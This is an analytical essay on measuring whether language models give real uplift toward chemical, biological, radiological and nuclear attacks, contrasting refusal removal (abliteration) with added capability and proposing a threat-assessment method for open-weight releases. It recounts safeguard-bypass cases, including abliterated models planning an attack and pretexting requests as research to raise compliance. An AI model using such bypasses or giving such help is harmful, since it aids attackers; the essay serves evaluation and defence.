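Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the 527-person study of attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that participants needed a little relevant education, except in the nuclear part. Each participant received a scenario with an attacker, a target and a budget. One group wrote a plan using a search engine and revised it on a second day with an unreleased Amazon model. Another group had only the search engine, and a third used the model from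 the start. The 67 experts who marked the plans did not know which ones were written with the model.

To show material uplift, the model had to improve one or more of the experts' ratings by at least 10 per cent of the scale. The improvement had to be statistically significant and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The team also set thresholds for the quality of the model's instruction and for how likely the experts thought the plans were to succeed.

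| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Conversations with expert-level instruction (threshold 10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Plans for which the model gave technical instruction (threshold 70%) | 97.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material (threshold) | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
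| Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. In the chemical tests, experts rated 69 per cent of the sampled conversations as expert-level, yet people using the model did not write materially better plans than people using a search engine. The model came close to the threshold only in helping people improve the practical side of plans they had already written.

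The criterion for technical instruction tests little more than compliance. A conversation qualified if a single reply contained a word such as "steps" from one list and a word such as "gram" from another. The scores of 96 per cent and above at least suggest that refusals seldom stopped the model from helping.

Nobody carried out a plan, so the chances of success in the table are guesses, and the experts' guesses differed widely. For the biological plans, technical experts put the chance of delivering the weapon at 7 per cent on average, while experts in terrorist operations put it at 25 per cent. The study used the lower figure.

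The thresholds for success are also crude. The team based them on how often known plots had succeeded, and few plots are known. The 2 per cent threshold for radiological mass casualties rests on one past case with 50 casualties. The team applied the thresholds only to plans that people wrote with the model's help. Plans written with a search engine might have met them too, so meeting them is not evidence of uplift.

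Some of the improvement in the revised plans could come from extra time, because people who revised with the model had four more hours to work on their plans and no group spent that time revising without it. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well reduces this problem, since everyone had the same time to write those.

After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. It reports that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. These changes may be adequate for a closed model, but users could undo both if Amazon published the weights.

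Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, report similar findings from a Nemesys exercise with nearly 800 participants, including meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. The two papers may describe at least some of the same work, so counting them as independent confirmation would be a mistake.

### Why good instructions can fail in the laboratory

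Models helped novices much more with Zhang and colleagues' computer-based problems than with the laboratory work in Hong's trial. The move from text to physical work may not explain the whole gap, because the participants and tasks also differed, and Amazon's written plans in biology showed no material uplift either. Still, records from Hong's trial suggest several reasons why a correct answer may not be enough.

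One is tacit knowledge, such as how to use a pipette accurately. So few participants could do this at first that Hong and colleagues added an easier standard on the second day so people could move on to the other tasks. A model can explain how to hold a pipette, but using one accurately takes practice. A model can also comment on a photograph of cells that look unhealthy, but 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so the models had only a novice's description to work from.

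Novices also struggle to get good answers from a model. Experts usually write the benchmark questions, and they use the right terms and include the details that matter. A novice may leave out one of these details or not know what to ask next. Using a model more did not solve this, since heavy users were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Over the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

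Errors also do more damage in a laboratory than in a written plan. A wrong quantity that may slightly lower a plan's mark can ruin days of work at the bench, with no sign of which step was at fault. If someone gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90 per cent of the time, the whole procedure will work in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

Even a correct protocol may not fit a particular experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks drawn from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. The paper describes such changes as routine and says that a correct one must account for earlier choices and later steps. An experienced scientist knows to make these changes, but a novice following a printed procedure may not realize that one is needed.

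Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so their participants never had to buy equipment, obtain a controlled substance or avoid attracting attention. They also worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them into a complete project. Making a real biological weapon would be harder in all these ways, with or without a model. These difficulties lower the absolute chance of success, but they do not show that a model would make less difference. A model could be quite useful for planning purchases, for instance.

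More practice could shift the result in either direction. The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and the team did not allow them to study at home. People with a year might learn from their mistakes until they no longer needed the model. Or they might use the model to get past the early steps, where it did seem to speed people up, and then have time to finish.

These obstacles are specific to physical work. In computer security, where an agent can carry out its own instructions, a correct answer is much closer to a successful attack.

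### Trials with refusals removed

The best way to measure what refusal removal adds would be to compare three groups of people: one with the ordinary model, one with the same model with its refusals removed, and one with only the internet. A 2024 Anthropic trial, listed in the 527-person study, came close to this. It had three arms and 30 participants, used both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude 3, and found no significant uplift. An OpenAI trial in the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, included a research variant of GPT-4 and found a mild benefit at most.

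Those models are now far out of date. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial with 8 to 10 people per group and reported scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. With groups that small, one or two unusual participants could change the ratios substantially. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. That standard requires less evidence than showing that the models did help, which is sensible for a company that has to decide before the evidence is conclusive.

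More recent open-weight models have had less testing of this kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The company tested whether its model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did, and hid the models' names from the participants. It concluded that neither model offers material uplift.

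The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Reflection says that individual plans could shift the averages substantially and that one was a significant outlier. Comparing two models shows only which one helps more. To show that neither helps, Reflection would need to compare both with people who had no model. The graders used a list of 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Unless they also checked that each was correct, they could have given a wrong plan full marks, as the FORTRESS graders did. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

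## The argument that an uncensored model is a weapon

Comparisons between people with and without a model are the best evidence of whether it would help with a weapon, but public debate seldom draws on them. It draws mostly on demonstrations in which someone asks a modified model a frightening question and the model answers. Many people conclude that an uncensored model is a weapon, or close to one. The argument is rarely set out in full, but it has to go something like this:

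1. The modified model answered a question that the original would have refused.
2. The answer was accurate.
3. The person could not easily have found it elsewhere.
4. It was what the person lacked.
5. Removing the refusals therefore created a risk that someone would make a weapon.

### What the demonstrations showed

The Financial Times tested modified models in 2026 with Alice, an AI security company. Its reporters used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The model then answered a question about the lethal dose of the poison ricin, a subject the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas in a crowded room. It also wrote code for stealing credit card details and stories describing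 child sexual abuse.

Alice also published its own test, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company abliterated six models and gave them 110 harmful prompts about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and violent extremism. The modified models complied with 96 to 100 per cent of the prompts. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, had refused every prompt before it was modified and refused none afterwards. Orr suggests that the strength of a model's original safety training has no effect on how well abliteration works. A test of six models with one tool can't establish that, and Hadetskyi and colleagues had much less success with Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7.

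On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried modified models at a closed briefing run by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE's researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico report. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

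Some of the lawmakers made larger claims afterwards. Representative Gabe Evans said models without safeguards had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Representative Andy Ogles said in a video quoted by WXXI News that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction".

This is good evidence that the models answered. Counts by Young and several other research teams also show that modified models usually comply. The rest of the argument needs a different kind of evidence.

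### Whether the answers were right

None of these accounts describes anyone checking the answers. The ricin answer could have been easy to check, because it is a single number that a reporter could compare with a toxicology reference, but the article doesn't say whether the model got it right. Battafarano, in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*, calls the answers at the House briefing "detailed", but a detailed answer about a nuclear bomb can still be wrong, and it would take a weapons specialist to tell.

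Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, was better able to judge a model's answer because he knows how members of Congress spend their days. He asked how to kidnap one, and said that within three seconds the model had suggested where to look for a member and the best places to carry out the kidnapping. He seems to have found the advice plausible.

Experts have found both scientific knowledge and errors in chatbots' answers about biological weapons. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that other researchers confirmed that some chatbots' answers combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. But GNET, a research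 network on extremism and technology, notes that experts found technical errors in one answer of several thousand words that resembled a protocol for making a virus. These were closed chatbots, so nobody had edited their weights.

Some capable models may be right often enough to be dangerous, which would support the argument. In Russinovich's tests, abliterated versions of gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b differed widely in how often their hazardous answers had a fatal flaw, so the danger depends heavily on which model is used. The organisers of the House briefing concealed which models they used, so outsiders can't repeat the questions and have an expert mark the replies.

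### Whether the information was already online

One objection is that a poisoner can look up the lethal dose of ricin, just as a reporter can. People with different interests make this objection. In an NPR report that WXXI News republished, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, said that AI is an information system akin to a search engine. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded similarly to the reports about their chatbots, saying that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, makes the same point about bomb-making and 3D-printed guns in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

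Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tried to test the objection in a benchmark it published on 1 July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The questions covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified. All were in English, and each model had one chance to answer each question, with no follow-ups.

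The organisation compared the answers with what was already public. Its director, Adam Hadley, says the team used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference. He says testers also need to judge whether answers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects are accurate.

Tech Against Terrorism reports that the models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. By that standard, roughly three-quarters of the responses that weren't outright refusals were useful to an attacker. Hadley adds that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public sources. Nine of them gave instructions he describes as practical and technically accurate.

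This is much better evidence than a demonstration, because the testers checked whether the answers were useful as well as whether the models gave them. But the comparison with public sources partly measures speed if the searcher gets only about as long as a user would spend with the model. Someone who searches for a week may still find an answer that a quick search would miss. Each model also gave about 90 responses, so a single one above the baseline is weak evidence of what the model usually provides.

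Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information. He told DW that models make the search faster, easier and more complete, which helps people who previously lacked the time or ability. He worries more that chatbots can hold a conversation, and he contrasts a manual with a "bomb-making coach". In his view, a model could help a little at a time, by correcting a misunderstanding, refining the choice of target or helping the person overcome a hesitation. He thinks objectors are wrong to imagine one decisive paragraph that turns a harmless person into a bomb-maker.

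Hadley's coaching argument is a good answer to the claim that a model is only a search engine. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices also did far better on computer-based biology problems with models than with the internet alone. But Hadley has changed the claim he is defending. The benchmark tested whether a single answer contained more than a search would find. It allowed no follow-up questions, so it neither supports nor undermines his claim that a model can coach someone over a long exchange.

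Researchers who doubt that AI will transform terrorism accept part of this. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) agree that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but they find limited evidence that the models significantly improve terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. They argue that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly forecasts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State group, think AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as the use of AI in planning. They also warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

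Hadley answers the sceptics with their own observation that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple, accessible and easy to adapt. He argues that an abliterated model on a private computer fits that description, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use such models, but it doesn't show that their attacks will work better, which is what Glazzard and colleagues doubt. Low cost, privacy and capability are also hard to combine, because a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is relatively weak, and a company that hosts a larger one can see what its users ask.

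### What an attacker lacks

Plutonium or enriched uranium is much harder to get than a description of a nuclear bomb. Someone who knows the lethal dose of a poison still has to obtain the poison. Experts quoted in the coverage that GNET summarises similarly cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce. Few people in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the laboratory tasks, with or without a model, which is consistent with that view.

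The objection is weaker for simple attacks, which need little that is hard to get. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about bladed weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Few people need instructions to use a knife, so a model that contributes to a stabbing may do so in some way other than by providing information.

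An uncensored model might contribute to an attack by encouraging the attacker. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that this worries him more than the instructions a model might give. He described abliterated models that responded enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. Dass notes that people in conflict zones used to contact potential attackers through social media and urge them on. He thinks some lone attackers now turn to AI for that support, though he doesn't claim that it has replaced the human planners.

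If that is right, a model could supply what an attacker lacked even if it contained no rare facts. But the evidence is thin. Emily Klein, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats and is unrelated to the AI company, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She suspects it can speed up someone's progress towards violence by validating their grievances.

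Real cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The link doesn't establish that the attacks would have failed without AI. In one case that DW describes, a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT, a closed service, to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in 2025.

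People who support violent groups have shown interest in modified models. According to WXXI News, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a chat room sympathetic to the Islamic State group who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building. The claim is evidence of what that person wanted from the model, but it is unknown whether the reply was useful.

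### How much removing the refusals changed

Even if a modified model gives someone accurate help that they could not find elsewhere, removing its refusals made a difference only if an unmodified model would not have given the same help.

The demonstrations tend to exaggerate this difference because of how the testers phrase their requests. Many of Alice's prompts state a criminal purpose, such as making a nerve agent for a terrorist attack. An ordinary model is very likely to refuse such prompts, but a real attacker can lie about the purpose. When Tech Against Terrorism changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, the models' compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

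The two abliterated models in the benchmark complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Abliteration therefore seems to produce much more compliance than a simple lie does, though the gain is smaller than a change from refusing everything to refusing nothing would suggest. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of models, and an attacker who kept trying other wordings would probably do better than 42 per cent.

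Most of the usable help in the benchmark came from models that still had their original refusals. If all 27 models answered the same number of questions, the two abliterated models, whose refusals had been removed, gave about 7 per cent of the responses. Even if all of those responses were useful, the other 25 models must have given useful help more than a quarter of the time for the overall rate to reach a third. At least seven of the nine models that gave accurate instructions about weapons or explosives must also have had their original refusals. The lowest-ranked models were the two abliterated ones and two from Mistral, and removing refusals adds little to a model that seldom refuses.

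The compliance rates in the organisation's announcement, 89 and 100 per cent, also don't measure how much useful help abliteration added. Measuring that would require comparing how useful each model's answers were before and after the edit. The organisation may have the data, because it tested the stripped models against their standard counterparts.

The word "created" in the argument's conclusion is also misleading when the model already had the information. The developer's training put the information there, and abliteration removes an obstacle to using it. Google's reply to the Financial Times and comments from a person close to Meta are partly about this earlier stage. Google called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but the person said the company assesses the capabilities of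 its open models and doesn't release any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

Such assessments are relevant only if the company tests a version without refusals, and the article doesn't report whether either company did. Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove its own guardrails, but OpenAI published scores for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained not to refuse. Although OpenAI used further training rather than abliteration, its test also measured what the model could do without refusals.

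### Why people confuse the two changes

It is easy to show that a model has stopped refusing, because a lawmaker or a television audience needs no training to see the difference between an apology and a list of instructions. Refusals are also easy to count. Measuring added capability would require experts to mark answers from both the original and modified models, and the result might be a change of two points on a test few people have heard of.

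Even careful reports can confuse compliance with usefulness. DW states that 32 per cent of the benchmark's queries produced usable information, and that this rose to 42 per cent when the testers presented the same question as research. But the 42 per cent is a compliance rate, and it rose from 17 per cent, not 32. The article's introduction also refers to a third of the chatbots when the figure is a third of the responses. Tech Against Terrorism itself warns that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, and that the severity of the assistance matters more.

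Evidence of accuracy is also dangerous to publish. Esvelt considered some of his conversations with chatbots too dangerous to share, according to Dance. Even a wrong answer can be risky to publish if an expert explains the mistake, because readers then learn how to correct it. Responsible testers therefore often report only that a model answered. A careless tester would report the same thing, so readers cannot easily tell which kind of test was done. Testers can partly solve this by publishing experts' marks without the answers, as OpenAI did with its threat-creation questions, but outsiders then have to trust the marking.

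Some testers also have a commercial interest in the result. Alice sells services for making AI systems safer, and Orr's article claims that any teenager can "immediately get detailed instructions" for making a drug or a bomb. That claim depends on the instructions being correct, which his compliance figures do not measure. Independent researchers have found similar figures, but the company has little commercial reason to dwell on answers that would fail. AI companies have the opposite incentive when they say their chatbots' answers are harmless because the information is public.

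Inconsistent vocabulary makes things worse. Politico and the House committee called the models at the briefing "jailbroken", a word that DW and many researchers use for getting past refusals with a clever prompt. "Uncensored" can refer to an abliterated model, one trained to comply, or one also trained on new material. According to WXXI News, NCITE found that abliterated models on the hosting site Hugging Face now outnumber those whose makers removed the guardrails in other ways, so the label most often describes a model that has learned nothing new. But a user can't tell exactly what a model's maker changed from the label or the model's replies. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the general point in their guidance, Help Net Security reports, that testing shows how a model behaves but not what it is.

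Writers can also assume that adding capability is cheap because removing refusals is. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that people can fine-tune open-weight models for almost any use, from customer service to automated cyberattacks. They then say that jailbreaking or fine-tuning a model to behave in unintended ways takes little expertise or money, and cite the thousands of uncensored models online. Those models are good evidence that removing refusals is cheap, but not that it is cheap to train a model to carry out a cyberattack it could not manage before. The cost of that training depends on the model and on how much of the skill it already has.

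### The opposite mistake

Removing refusals can still matter even though it adds no capability. How much it matters depends on what the model can already do and who can use it. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss, for example, showed most of the ability that the fully trained version showed on OpenAI's threat-creation questions.

For some kinds of harm, the user needs little more than a compliant answer, so objections about expert knowledge and laboratory skill don't apply. The three things that the modified Gemma 3 produced for the Financial Times differ in this respect. Advice about a toxic gas has to be correct, and someone has to obtain the gas and carry out the attack. Code for stealing card details has to work, which the user can check by running it. A story describing child sexual abuse is harmful as soon as the model has written it. Phishing also requires little beyond the model's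 answer, since fraudsters can judge for themselves whether a message looks convincing.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't solve this problem. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing such material from the training data could make a model "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. Without refusals, a model that knows no virology might still help a stalker find someone's address.

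Removing refusals also matters more as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and have since exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. Those results are for leading models, many of them closed, but The Irish Times reports that open systems have historically narrowed the gap within six to 12 months. Removing the refusals from a weak model in 2023 exposed very little, but doing so to a model that outperforms experts could expose a great deal, even though the edit adds no more than it did before.

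The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the possible consequences of removing safety features grow as the models become more powerful. Her claim is about the models' capabilities, and it holds even if removing the safety features adds no new ones.

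The scale of use also matters. Weidmann says that people have made more than 3,500 models with his tool, and that users have downloaded them 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. One person may account for many downloads, and many users have lawful reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. But if even a small proportion want help with fraud or violence, a modest benefit to each could add up to considerable harm.

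Finally, when someone runs an abliterated model on a private computer, no company has a chance to notice that the user is dangerous. DW reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a school shooting. Whether or not OpenAI had a duty to report the activity, it could have done so only because the conversations passed through its computers, which would not have happened if the user had run a downloaded model.

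## What the distinction means for threat assessment

An evaluator of an open-weight model should assume that somebody will remove its refusals, because doing so costs so little. Whether anyone will add a dangerous capability is less certain, because that depends on who has the data, money and expertise.

### A method in four steps

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could proceed as follows:

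1. Remove the refusals by several methods, and keep the version that refuses least without losing general ability.
2. Give that version a browser and free tools, and have experts check whether its answers are right.
3. Estimate what each kind of attacker could add with their own data, money and skill.
4. Compare the result with what the same attacker could do without the model.

The first two steps are close to the advice of Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards, and cite evidence that it widens as models get larger. They also tell developers to assess "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning the most a well-resourced attacker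 could get by fine-tuning. This produces one figure, for the strongest attacker. A threat assessment also needs separate estimates for weaker attackers, because there are more of them and they can't do the same training.

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator takes 100 harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of a dangerous project, and estimates how many a novice, a skilled individual and a funded group could each complete. Model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and Model B refuses 20 per cent. The novice can download a version of either model with the refusals removed, but can't add anything to it. The skilled individual can also give it specialist documents, and the funded group can train it on its own data.

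| Tasks completed out of 100 (invented) | Novice | Skilled individual | Funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without either model | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| Model A as released | 11 | 42 | 75 |
| Model A without refusals | 25 | 52 | 78 |
| Model A without refusals, plus the attacker's additions | 25 | 57 | 86 |
| Model B as released | 16 | 44 | 76 |
| Model B without refusals | 17 | 45 | 76 |
| Model B without refusals, plus the attacker's additions | 17 | 49 | 84 |

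Model B looks more dangerous if the evaluator tests only the released versions, because it helps the novice with six extra tasks, while Model A helps with one. Once somebody removes the refusals, which had hidden Model A's greater capability, Model A helps with 15 extra tasks and Model B with seven.

The source of the gain also depends on the attacker. Removing Model A's refusals lets the novice complete 14 more tasks and the funded group only three more, while the group's own training adds another eight. If the project requires 80 tasks, the novice falls far short with either model. The group succeeds with either, but only after training. An evaluator who stopped at the second step, before the group's training, would have put the group at 78 tasks with Model A and wrongly concluded that it would fail.

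A real evaluator could not fill in this table so precisely. Trials with people can supply some of the novice's figures, though the ranges are wide. The funded group's figures would have to come from training experiments like OpenAI's and a good deal of judgement. Reporting ranges and marking which figures are guesses would be more honest.

### Who can make which change

The third step requires a description of each attacker. Zhang (2026) proposes six attributes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. (This is James Zhang of Tsinghua University, not the lead author of the novice biology study.) The scheme comes from earlier research on terrorism, weapons and computer crime, and nobody has yet shown that it improves an evaluation.

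Technical sophistication has five tiers. A Basic actor can write prompts for an existing service, and an Intermediate actor can run a model independently. An Advanced actor can connect the model to tools and build automated workflows around it. An Expert can change the model's weights, and a Pioneer can do things the field had not thought possible.

Zhang puts abliteration in the Expert tier with every kind of fine-tuning. That tier fits someone who edits the weights by hand, but automated tools have made removing refusals much easier than training a model in virology. The tiers in the table are adjusted for this.

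| Change | Lowest tier that could make it | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Expert by hand, Intermediate with an automated tool | Very little |
| Training in new knowledge or skills | Expert | Suitable data, and an expert or a program to check the results |
| Retrieval and tools | Advanced for a custom system, Basic if the service includes search | The right documents or tools, and enough knowledge to judge the answers |

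Using a model that someone else has modified takes less skill than modifying one. An Intermediate actor can run a modified model privately, and a Basic actor can use one through a hosted service.

Tests of an open-weight model should use a version without refusals, even when they are meant to represent novices. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Zhang recommends that evaluators match their methods to the attacker, for instance by testing jailbreak prompts for a Basic actor and fine-tuning for an Expert, but with an open-weight model this would underestimate what a Basic actor can do.

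The other attributes help estimate added capability. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has several months and less than $1,000. Zhang suggests that a model would help this person more with planning than with gaps in knowledge. The microbiologist could judge a trained model's answers but could not train a model. Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five people with $50,000 to $1 million and no more than a week. The group could pay for a training run, but it has little time and knows too little about its target to check the results. Both would probably rely on models that other people had modified.

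### When different people make the two changes

These profiles describe what an attacker can do alone, but several people can share the work without ever meeting. A biology start-up might train an open-weight model on years of laboratory records, then publish the weights so that other scientists can use them. Somebody else could remove the refusals with an automated tool, and a third person could download the result. That person might want to cause harm and could never have trained the model, but the start-up, which had no wish to harm anyone, has already trained it with its own data and expertise.

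METR notes that a start-up of this kind was outside the threat model for gpt-oss, but OpenAI's experiments still help estimate what some of these start-ups could achieve. The effect of a training run doesn't depend on the trainer's motive, so a start-up with similar data and a smaller budget would probably have achieved no more than OpenAI did. But a start-up may have records that OpenAI lacked, or may spend much more on training.

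Publishing a specialist model would not give every user the specialist's results. In the invented example, much of the funded group's score comes from its members, so a novice who downloaded the group's version of Model A would not complete 86 tasks, but would probably complete more than 25. An evaluator who assumed that novices can add no capability would miss this gain.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once someone shares such a model, others can use it without doing any training themselves.

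The original developer can't predict every data set a later company might use. The start-up can better test its own model, because it knows what it added and employs people who can judge the answers. It could remove the refusals from its version and test it before publishing the weights. If it published without testing, it would be hard to determine who was responsible for any harm. Casper and colleagues warn that this is a general problem when many parties modify and redistribute a model, often in different countries.

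### Marginal and absolute risk

The fourth step, comparing the model with what an attacker already has, measures marginal risk. Suppose an older open-weight model, Model C, already allows a novice to complete 24 of the 100 tasks once its refusals are removed. The novice could complete 25 with Model A, so publishing it adds one task. The absolute risk is all 25 tasks, including those the novice could already complete with Model C.

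In the January 2025 edition of their safety report, Bengio and colleagues argue that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate. Withholding Model A would deny researchers and businesses a useful model while taking almost nothing away from the novice. Marginal risk is also the natural measure for a single developer, because the developer can decide whether to publish its own model but can't recall Model C.

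The main argument for also measuring absolute risk is Wallace and colleagues' warning that small increases add up. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it helps a novice with at most three more tasks than the best model already available. If the best available model helps with 10 tasks, ten releases could bring the total to 40 without breaking the rule, because each would raise the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline, such as what novices could do before any of these models existed, would show the whole increase.

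Absolute risk also depends on society's defences. Tse and colleagues include these in their thresholds, so the same capability might be acceptable in one year and not in another. For example, if suppliers started screening all DNA orders, a model's advice on assembling a virus would become less dangerous.

Marginal risk is hard to measure because evaluators have to agree on what attackers already have. A closed model belongs in that baseline only to the extent that an attacker could get its help despite its refusals and the provider's monitoring. Zhang warns that developers who assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". One company might measure what its model adds for a novice who has a search engine, and another what its model adds for a graduate who has last year's best open-weight model. Their results could differ widely even if the two models were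 identical.

According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models. A developer's claim that a model's marginal risk is low therefore means little unless the developer specifies the attacker and the alternatives. If the developer also reported absolute risk, outsiders could see whether a series of such releases was approaching a dangerous level.

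### Newer models and the open-weight lag

An attacker can also gain capability by waiting for a better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Casper and colleagues give a gap of 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as only several months. These estimates are not fully independent. Zhang traces the safety report's figure to Epoch AI, a research institute. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

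Waiting that long could help an attacker more than either modification. On the laboratory troubleshooting tests, all of OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss improved its score by less than the closed model o3's original lead over it. If open-weight models caught up with o3 within a year, an attacker could gain more by downloading one for free than by making those changes. The step from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 was a gain of this kind in cyber security.

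Modifications still matter when better models arrive, because a group that repeats its specialist training on the new model may be well ahead of anyone who only downloaded it. The lag describes average performance on popular benchmarks, so it may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

Some attackers plan so quickly that they have to use the models and modifications already available. Zhang cites a study of terrorism cases in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Among the 272 cases with usable information about timing, one in five plots took no more than ten days to plan, and almost all were over within three years.

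The lag between closed and open-weight models gives evaluators some warning. If a closed model passes a dangerous threshold today with its safeguards switched off, evaluators should expect an open-weight model to do the same fairly soon, perhaps within a year. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen defences, even if they don't know which developer will publish the model.

### Rules for people who modify models

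The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that modifications above the one-third threshold do.

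Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a substitute. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. (An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.)

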